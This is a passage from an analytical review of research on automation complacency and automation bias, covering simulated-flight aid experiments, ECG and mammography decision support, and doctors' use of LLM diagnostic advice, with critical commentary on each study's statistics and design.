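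*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested for complacency in two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment with 24 people that appears to be the first of the two. On a computer screen, each person used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges.

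Sixteen malfunctions occurred every 10 minutes, and each time a gauge's pointer moved off centre. If the monitor detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the monitor missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on. The person then had to notice the pointer and press a key before the malfunction disappeared, 10 seconds after it began.

The experimenters varied whether the monitor's reliability changed over time. In the constant group, the monitor caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every 10-minute block for half the people, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. In the variable group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block, so its average reliability was the same in both groups. Parasuraman and his co-authors expected the constant group to form a fixed opinion of the monitor early on and stop questioning it.

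All participants knew that the monitor was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, although their instructions were to focus on the other two tasks. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the monitor's failures they caught in the first block, but the variable group caught significantly more in every later block. Its detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes.

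Within the constant group, people whose monitor missed 7 malfunctions per block did no better than people whose monitor missed 2. This is surprising, because an aid that misses nearly half of all malfunctions gives people little reason to relax. The subgroups were small, so a real difference could have gone undetected. A person who caught a malfunction that the monitor had missed saw the pointer return to the centre at once, but a malfunction that both missed corrected itself while the light stayed green. This feedback may also have contributed, because people who rarely looked would not have learned how often the monitor failed.

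In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to supervise, and they detected the monitor's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them only when they had other work. This suggests that trust in the monitor affects how people divide their attention when several tasks compete for it. The result does not fit the idea that constant reliability simply makes people too trusting to look.

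The damage can be hard to see while the automation is working. If the monitor catches a share *r* of malfunctions and the person catches a share *d* of the rest, together they catch *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*. With *r* = 0.875, the total is 97.5% if the person catches 80% of the malfunctions the monitor misses, and 92.5% if they catch 40%. If the monitor stops working and the person's habits don't change, those totals fall to 80% and 40%. Parasuraman and colleagues simulated this by switching the monitor off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

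### How often people ought to check

Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. People with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, so even those who divide their attention optimally will miss some events. Infrequent checking is a fault only if it falls below the optimal rate. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

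In the gauge task, a malfunction that the monitor missed lasted 10 seconds. Someone who always notices an off-centre pointer will catch 80% of these malfunctions by glancing at the gauges every 12.5 seconds, and 40% by glancing every 25 seconds. Over 10 minutes, the more frequent checker makes 24 extra glances, which catch 0.8 more malfunctions on average if the monitor misses 2, and 2.8 more if it misses 7. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a glance harms the other tasks and how much a missed malfunction matters. Participants knew that they should focus on tracking and fuel while still supervising the monitor, but those instructions don't determine an optimal rate of glancing.

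*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies a standard for how people should check automation by assigning penalties to different ways of dividing attention. In this model, the best checking strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. Applying the model to data from an earlier experiment showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation checked it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. These judgments of efficiency depend on the penalties the model's designers chose, so they cannot settle what the participants should have done.

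Parasuraman and colleagues' results partly answer Moray. The variable group caught more of the monitor's failures without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. If checking more often did not harm performance on the other tasks, the constant group was checking too little. But with 24 people, the experiment could have missed a small drop in performance, and it did not measure how tiring the extra checking was. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later developed an account of both complacency and automation bias that also gives attention a central role.

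The same problem of optimal effort arises with advice from AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident, which could be complacency or a sensible way to save effort for harder cases. In their analysis, the best policy lets the AI decide alone when it is confident and gives people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

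## Simulated flight with an imperfect automated aid

The automated monitor in the gauge experiment could fail only by missing a malfunction, but an aid that recommends actions can also recommend the wrong one. In the 1990s, aviation researchers began to test whether people would notice such errors. They made the aid fail at chosen moments during simulated flights, while other information on the screen let people discover the mistake.

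### A computer that suggested a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each used one of three versions of a planning program, assigned at random. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking from one navigational point to the next, and the program calculated the fuel and arrival time. The second version could also, when asked, find the shortest route within limits on turbulence and rain. The automatic version had the same tools but suggested a route as soon as the case began.

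All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio met thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms, even though the storms might grow and close the gap. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose this route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who received one automatically.

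With groups this small, a difference between one pilot and four could easily be due to chance (p = .30 on Fisher's exact test). The first case gives firmer evidence that the program influenced people, though its suggestion in that case was reasonable. All 30 pilots went north of a storm. Of the 20 who could get a suggestion, 18 took the program's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther away. The program helped in the second case, where 19 of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion went north, while four of the sketchers flew south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel.

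Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation for the bad choices in the third case. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the pilots who sketched their own routes and three of those who could ask for a suggestion. Several of the nine rejected a western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near its end, then fell back on the program's route without examining it as critically.

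The version of the program also affected what pilots looked at. In the first case, sketchers had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in on the point where it ran close to the storm and wondered whether the forecast was right. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on a map of the whole country and saw nothing wrong. But sketchers did not always plan well. In the third case, one chose the bad eastern route on their own by considering each leg separately, and another flew all the way around the storms, using 24% more fuel than the better western route.

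### An engine fire that was not there

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the simulated flights, which went from Los Angeles to San Francisco on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the crew-alerting system falsely announced one, virtually all the pilots still shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, these pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

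When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots how they had reached their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been present. They may have assumed during the flight that these cues were there, or filled them in later. Either way, a pilot's sincere report of having checked is weak evidence that the pilot did so.

Since everyone in this study had the automation, it could not show how many of the errors people would have made without it.

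### One hundred events with and without an aid

Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that made this comparison with 80 undergraduates. Half had an automated aid. Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a screen divided into four parts:

- At the top right, a circular target drifted about, and the student used a joystick to keep it centred on a symbol for the aircraft. This task needed the steadiest attention.
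- At the bottom right, a square representing the aircraft moved across a map. When it passed a red or blue triangle, the student pressed the button of that colour, as if radioing the aircraft's position.
- At the bottom left were four gauges. When a pointer entered a red zone, the student pressed that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges were in the red at once. The pointer returned to normal after 10 seconds if the student did nothing.
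- At the top left, the aid announced events and told the student what to do. Students without the aid received no messages.

The flight included 100 events, about one every 40 seconds. The aid gave the right directive for 88, missed six and gave a wrong directive for another six. A wrong directive might, for example, be to press a different button when the readings on three gauges required a reset. The experimenters told students with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the gauges and map were always right.

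Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of these. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly half followed five or six, and only one student followed none. Yet the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses.

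| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right directive | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.01 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The 6.01 is inferred by subtracting the other two unaided figures from the unaided total. It slightly exceeds the possible maximum, perhaps because of rounding or missing data, but it implies that students without the aid made almost no mistakes on the events for which the aid gave wrong directives.

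Skitka writes at one point that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the six unannounced events, but they missed 2.44 of the six, which makes their accuracy 59%. The table supports the lower figure, since the column for students with the aid adds up to the reported total only if they caught 3.56 events. Aviation Today's account of the journal version also reports that they missed 41% of these events, while students without the aid missed 3%. It gives 65% as the share of wrong directives that people followed, which matches 3.92 out of six, so the figure probably ended up in the wrong sentence of the NASA report.

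In the abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write that people without the aid outperformed people with it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid were ahead by five.

### What the aid gained and what it cost

The aid added about 11 correct responses on the events it handled well, but reduced them by about two on the events it missed and by about four on those where it gave wrong directives. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, and its failures were again split evenly between missed events and wrong directives, the aid would stop helping once it failed on about 20% of events. People might watch a worse aid more closely, though, so the true figure could be higher. The calculation also gives all events equal weight, but in a real cockpit one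 missed fire could matter more than hundreds of correct radio calls.

A student who obeyed every directive and never looked at the gauges or map would have got 88 events right, almost the same as the average of 88.67 for students with the aid. Those students caught some of the aid's failures, but they also got about five events wrong when its directive was right.

The two kinds of events were scored differently, which affects some of these comparisons. Any response to the six unannounced events counted as noticing them, even if the student pressed the wrong button, while responses to the 88 ordinary events had to be correct. This may explain why students without the aid scored 97% on the unannounced events but only 82% on the ordinary ones. If so, they saw most events but sometimes pressed the wrong button, and much of the aid's benefit came from telling people which button to press.

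The students who made these errors underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when both figures were actually about 94%. Yet they relied on it more than the gauges justified. This is a clear example of the gap between trust and reliance that Lee and See describe.

Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong directives (a correlation of .66) and missed more events (.44). Skitka compares this with social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when working in a group. But students answered the questions about responsibility after the task, so those who had watched the gauges less may have been describing what they did.

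Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid had failed made fewer errors. Skitka's text describes the reverse, that students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table shows negative correlations between estimated failures and errors. Checking the gauges may have shaped students' opinions of the aid, since those who checked would have found more of its failures.

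### A second person, instructions and accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested several possible remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. In the pairs, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. In training, the researchers told some crews that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others that they *must*. They told a third group that they must check, and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

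Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. Having a second person did not significantly change either kind of error, and neither did the "Verify" prompt. Crews who were required to check followed 3.31 wrong directives, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by crews who were allowed but not required to check. Crews who had been taught about these errors followed 2.59. None of the training changed the number of events people missed.

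Surprisingly, the second person did not help. If two people each miss 31% of events and watch independently, both will miss only about 10%. The pairs would then have missed about 0.6 of the six events, well over one event fewer than one person alone. With 48 crews of each size, a difference of about 0.7 would have been significant, so the experiment could have detected a benefit that large but could not rule out a small one. A parallel NASA study found both kinds of error in two-person crews of trained pilots, although it had no single pilots for comparison.

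Learning about the errors may have helped only with wrong directives because a directive gives people a specific moment to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts them to look, so they have to keep watching. The experiment did not test this explanation. Skitka also does not report whether the trained crews followed fewer correct directives. If they did, the training may have made them less compliant in general rather than better at spotting errors. The trained crews still followed 43% of the wrong directives, shortly after hearing that people tend to make this mistake.

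Evidence on accountability is mixed. In the study of airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more, so the pattern doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking.

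In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a clearer effect in another simulated flight task. People made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The two results may differ because professional pilots already felt about as accountable as an experimenter could make them, but the studies also used different tasks and different ways of making people accountable.

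### Giving people both sources at once

People might follow a wrong directive because they never look at the gauges, or because they look and believe the computer instead. Skitka calls the first short-circuited analysis and the second discounting. To distinguish between them, she ran three studies in which participants read what the computer and the gauges showed, along with how reliable each was. Since participants didn't have to check the gauges themselves, a preference for the computer would suggest discounting.

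In the airplane study, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem. The versions varied how often the computer was right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time), how often the gauges were right (the same three rates), and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

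The average score was 0.01, so students had no overall preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, regardless of how far away the airport was. Individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took to mean that some people consistently favoured the gauges and others the computer. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. Someone who chose the computer in those six, and the more reliable source in the other 12, would choose the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, averaging +0.33. Choosing the gauges in those six would give −0.33. So even people with a strong preference may have followed it only when the two sources were equally reliable.

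The car and nuclear studies added a choice between acting and doing nothing. In the car study, 69 students imagined driving home at night when either the computer or the gauges indicated that the engine was overheating and that they should stop. The other source showed no problem. The average score was balanced, at −0.01, but in a safe neighbourhood students tended to follow whichever source implied that they should stop, even if it was the less reliable one. In an unsafe neighbourhood, they showed no clear preference.

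In the nuclear study, 61 students decided whether to shut down a reactor, which could cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours. A positive score meant that students followed the computer more often than the gauges, and the average was 0.04. When the computer recommended a shutdown, the average was 0.36, meaning students followed the computer in 68% of their choices. When the gauges indicated a shutdown, the average was −0.38, meaning students followed the gauges in 69%. They were about equally willing to shut down the reactor on either source's evidence. Their preference for a shutdown was stronger when an overheating core could release radioactivity.

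Skitka calls this an action bias and describes acting on the less reliable source as the less rational choice. But the more reliable source can still be wrong, and the costs of the two mistakes differ. Suppose that the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong, and their errors are independent. If overheating and normal operation were equally likely beforehand, the odds of overheating are

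(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.44,

or a probability of 31%. Many people would accept a few hours without electricity to avoid a 31% chance of releasing radioactivity. Real reactors seldom overheat, so the true probability would be much lower, but the students had no information about that. Their choices may reflect sensible caution as much as bias.

These results also matter for the flight experiments, in which the aid's wrong directives called for an action when the gauges generally indicated that no action, or a different one, was needed. Some commission errors may therefore reflect a readiness to act on any warning, automated or not. The students also faced little penalty for pressing a button unnecessarily.

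### Failing to check or failing to believe

All three studies are evidence against the idea that people discount gauge readings in favour of a computer's advice. When people had the readings in front of them, they gave the gauges as much weight as equally reliable information from a computer. In the simulated flights, they had to look for the readings while keeping a target centred, and they followed most of the computer's wrong directives. Skitka concludes that people make both kinds of error mainly because they don't look at the gauges.

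The argument depends on comparing two very different situations. Students reading a scenario had no joystick to control and were told in every question how reliable each source was. A person under pressure might see a gauge, forget that it is always right, and go along with the computer. The scenarios show only that people don't discount gauges when it is easy to weigh them properly.

Mosier's later work supports the idea that people fail to notice conflicts between displays. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) argues that many, if not most, errors of judgment in electronic cockpits are failures to notice that one piece of information doesn't fit the rest. Her examples include an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the setting "−33" meant 3,300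 feet per minute. Such mistakes can be hard to catch because the meaning of cockpit displays changes with the mode, so a pilot may have to compare several displays to see that anything is wrong.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the explanation more directly. They had 24 people manage faults in a simulated process and recorded which information each person opened before accepting an aid's diagnosis. People generally checked less than they needed to, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Training that exposed people to the aid's failures led them to check more, but still not completely.

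People sometimes followed wrong advice even after checking it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, concluded that participants followed wrong diagnoses because they had not opened all the relevant information, had discounted evidence against the diagnosis, or had looked at the evidence without taking it in. In their accountability paper, Skitka and her co-authors had also attributed commission errors both to neglected information and to a belief that automated aids have better judgment.

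The flight-planning results are also hard to explain as a simple failure to look beyond the computer's advice. Most of the ten pilots who automatically received the bad route had worked out alternatives in detail, but four still chose it. They compared the routes unevenly, applying tests to the alternatives that they did not apply to the computer's suggestion. A rule requiring pilots to look at other options would not have helped them much.

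### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Most participants in Skitka's experiments were students with little practice, taking part for course credit. The pilots in the false-fire study had far more expertise and made the same kind of error, so inexperience can't fully explain the error. But that study had no comparison group of pilots without automation, so it is weaker evidence of how much the aid contributed.

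The perfectly accurate gauges are less realistic. When an alarm and a gauge disagree in a real cockpit, either may be faulty. If the gauges had been right 90% of the time, a student who believed a 94%-accurate aid would often have made the better choice, as students did in the airplane study when the computer was more reliable. Perfect gauges are useful because they make it clear which responses are errors. But they also make the aid unnecessary for anyone able to watch everything, so the experiment tests how people use an aid that mainly saves them effort, whereas many real aids provide information that a person could not get otherwise.

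Commission errors cannot be compared directly between the two groups because students without the aid received no wrong directives to follow. The inferred total in the table partly fills this gap, since students without the aid made almost no mistakes on those events. Aviation Today cites a study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose electronic checklists sensed the state of the aircraft. This is probably the 1992 study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani on which Skitka based her airplane scenario. It suggests that automation can considerably increase such errors among trained pilots as well.

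The most serious objection is the one Moray raised about the gauge experiment, that people who skip some checks may be dividing their attention sensibly. Students with the aid received 94 directives and followed about four wrong ones. Someone who checked every directive would make about 24 checks for each error avoided, while also trying to keep the target centred.

Two results weaken this objection. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it and reported the same effort and difficulty, so any attention they saved by checking less brought no measurable benefit in the tracking task. Students without the aid also caught 97% of the six unannounced events, so they could handle the monitoring. However, the tracking measure was noisy and could have missed a small improvement. An experiment that paid people separately for tracking and for catching events would give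 a clearer standard for how often they should check.

### Complacency and automation bias as problems of attention

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought this work together with the research on monitoring. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, but the paper argued that the two overlap, because both often begin when a person directs attention away from the information that would reveal a failure. Complacency appears when people have other tasks to do, as in the gauge experiment. Both problems occur in experts and novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them.

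In their account, a lapse of attention can mean skipping the gauges or looking at them but processing too little of what they show. The account therefore covers people who opened the right information and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. It also fits the crew study, in which a reminder to verify had little effect and the second person had arithmetic to do. It explains less about the pilots who compared routes carefully but unevenly, or the students who preferred to shut down a reactor.

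Parasuraman and Manzey also describe how the habit of not checking can grow. If people check less and nothing goes wrong, checking seems unnecessary, so they check even less. Noticing a failure can reverse this, but a reliable aid rarely fails. About 6% of the directives in Skitka's experiment were wrong, so a student who checked ten at random had roughly an even chance of finding no mistake. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 directives, a person who checks 100 has about a 90% chance of finding no mistake.

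## Doctors and other professionals: experiments, records of use and accident reports

Most people who followed wrong directives in simulated flight were students. Doctors train for years, and their mistakes can kill, so they might treat a computer's advice more carefully. Medical researchers have run experiments to test whether they do. Hospital records and surveys show how often professionals use decision aids at work.

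### Diagnoses gained and lost

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) tested two diagnostic programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference, on 216 people at three American medical centres. A third were faculty members, a third senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and a third final-year students. For each of nine difficult cases based on real patients, participants listed possible diagnoses, entered the findings into one of the programs, saw its ranked list of diseases and then wrote a new list.

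The right diagnosis was on people's lists in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it. People added it in 232 cases (12.0%) and dropped it in 117 (6.0%), so the losses offset about half the gains. They dropped the right diagnosis in about 15% of the cases where they already had it and added it in about 20% of the cases where they didn't.

Nobody reconsidered the cases without a program, so some of these changes may have come simply from looking at the case again. The figures also combine consultations in which the program listed the right disease with those in which it did not. But other studies with a similar design found losses of about the same size. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) lists three in which clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7%, 8% and 11% of cases. In the first, the share of right answers still rose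 from 29% to 50%. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathologists estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour. AI advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate in 7% of cases but improved their performance overall.

### Wrong readings of heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines print a computer's interpretation on the tracing, so the doctor gets the advice without asking for it and may read it before examining the tracing.

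In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 residents read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. When the computer was right, seeing its interpretation raised the residents' accuracy from 53.1% to 68.1%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = .13). Overall, their accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points.

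The residents agreed with the computer's mistakes 68% of the time when they saw them and 35% when they did not. This difference is much larger than the fall in accuracy, probably because many residents who copied the computer's mistake would otherwise have made a different one. If a right interpretation always raised accuracy by 15 points and a wrong one always lowered it by 8.4, the computer would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. An aid can therefore raise average accuracy and still cause many errors that matter.

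A wrong computer interpretation can also affect treatment without changing how the doctor reads the tracing. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents the same ECG, with or without a wrong computer interpretation. The interpretation had no detectable effect on the residents' own readings, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who read the tracing as showing a lack of blood flow, 54% of those who saw the wrong interpretation recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not. The computer may have made them surer of their own reading. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect may differ for other ECGs, but it shows that researchers who record only the diagnosis can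 miss some of the harm.

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) reports the same pattern among 30 hospital fellows reading 100 ECGs. Correct proposals from the computer made them more accurate, and incorrect ones made them substantially less accurate. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so feeling unsure was not a reliable sign that they should check.

Goddard pooled the results of Tsai, Southern and two other experiments. People made errors in 54% of cases when they received wrong advice and in 42% of the same kinds of cases when they received none. Goddard estimates that wrong advice raised the risk of error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). These cases were hard, since people often made errors even without advice. On easier cases, the same number of extra errors would be a much larger relative increase.

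Patient records show that doctors also miss such mistakes at work. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these two heart-rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of these errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulant drugs they did not need. The records can't show how many of the 36 the doctors would have misdiagnosed without the software.

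### Cancers that the computer did not mark

In breast screening, professionals called readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas so that readers don't overlook them. It is not meant to judge whether an area is cancerous. Readers are supposed to examine the images before looking at the marks.

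Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what happens when the software misses a cancer. They chose 60 cases, half of them with cancer. The software had failed to mark the cancer in 20 of those 30 cases, about twice the usual share. Twenty readers, who were not told this, examined the cases with the software's output and recalled only 52% of the cancer cases. The researchers therefore asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without the software, and this group recalled 68%.

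| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

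The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the software also did worse on cancers it had marked correctly, although that difference was not significant. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which would explain why they did better on normal cases. But the gap was 25 points for unmarked cancers and 9 points for correctly marked ones, so a general difference between the groups is unlikely to explain all of it. The group with the software also included more radiologists (12 versus 6), which should have helped it if anything.

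We can't infer the software's net effect in practice from this result, because real screening has far fewer cancers and the software misses a smaller share of them. An earlier trial by Taylor and colleagues was a fairer test. Fifty readers examined 180 cases both with and without the software, in random order, and on average it neither helped nor harmed their performance.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed that trial and argued that the average concealed opposite effects. With the software, the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal cases recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones.

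The loss among the best readers is less certain than it looks. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, and the loss amounts to about 13 decisions out of 90. They also identified the best readers by their performance without the software. Some of those readers had probably been lucky in those sessions and would have done a little worse the next time, with or without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this affected the result much, because readers' overall ability was not significantly related to the share of cancers they recalled. But that relationship was close to significant (p = .08), so I would treat the finding as a good reason to look for such effects in other data.

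### Several mechanisms behind "over-reliance"

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that "over-reliance" is a poor explanation for why readers missed cancers the software had not marked. In their account, several different processes can make people miss more when they have an aid, and some of these don't involve trust.

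Readers may stop searching an image early when it has no marks, because they assume that it is probably normal. This is closest to what people usually mean by complacency.

Other readers may find the cancer and then dismiss it. A reader who sees a faint shadow might normally call the woman back as a precaution, but decide against it because the software did not mark the area. That reader has searched properly but used the software for diagnosis, which it was not designed for.

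Readers may also become stricter about what counts as suspicious. A screening programme can handle only so many recalls, so if the software's marks lead to extra recalls, readers may compensate by recalling fewer women with borderline signs that the software did not mark. They might then find more cancers overall but still miss some they would have found without the software.

False marks can cause errors too. Earlier evaluations of the software found about two marks per case, nearly all of them false. Dismissing these leaves less time and attention for the rest of the image. Even a reader who hardly trusts the software may miss a cancer because of it, by overlooking a correct mark that sits among several obviously wrong ones.

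Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The readers who had the software in the 2004 study had all taken part in Taylor's trial, where a third of the cases had cancer. Among the trial's unmarked cases, the share was lower, between about one in twelve and one in four depending on the set, so the absence of marks was evidence that a case was normal. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer, so relying on the absence of marks, which had helped the readers before, now misled them. Half of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the marks had been more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones.

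These processes call for different remedies. Requiring readers to record a decision before they see the marks might stop them cutting their search short. It would help less with readers who have become stricter about borderline signs, and the extra step could add to the time pressure that causes other errors. Training people to trust the software less would not help those who already distrust it.

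### Workload, experience and training

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) screened 13,821 papers for their systematic review of automation bias and included 74, from medicine and other fields. They concluded that people were more prone to this bias when they trusted the aid, lacked confidence in themselves or had a heavy workload. Experience with the task, training and accountability tended to reduce it. So did some design features, such as showing a confidence level for each piece of advice, or giving people information instead of telling them what to do.

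The evidence that workload increases automation bias is weaker in medicine than in aviation. In the gauge experiment, people missed the monitor's failures only when they had other tasks to do, but the mammogram readers had just one task. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) tested workload more directly by having 120 medical students prescribe drugs on a computer. The students missed more prescribing errors when the software wrongly failed to warn them than when they had no warnings at all, and many acted on false warnings. Neither interruptions nor more complex prescriptions made the bias worse. Inattention may still be the cause, since people can neglect to check even when they have time.

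Experience seems to protect radiologists only partly from wrong advice. In an experiment reported by Inside Precision Medicine, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Nobody read the images without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to the AI and how much to the difficulty of the images.

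Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

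Both groups had AI advice, so that loss combines the harm of reading a wrong recommendation with the missed benefit of a right one. The trial used GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, but this matters less because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A better model should give wrong advice less often, but the trial measures what doctors do when they receive it. Lyell and colleagues warn that people are less likely to catch errors in highly accurate systems.

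Doctors can also gain too little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. The doctors with GPT-4 wrote their own questions for it, so some may have asked poor ones. Others may have received good answers and ignored them.

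### Aids that doctors know about but do not use

In most experiments, the researchers showed people the advice, but at work, professionals often have to decide whether to seek it, and many don't.

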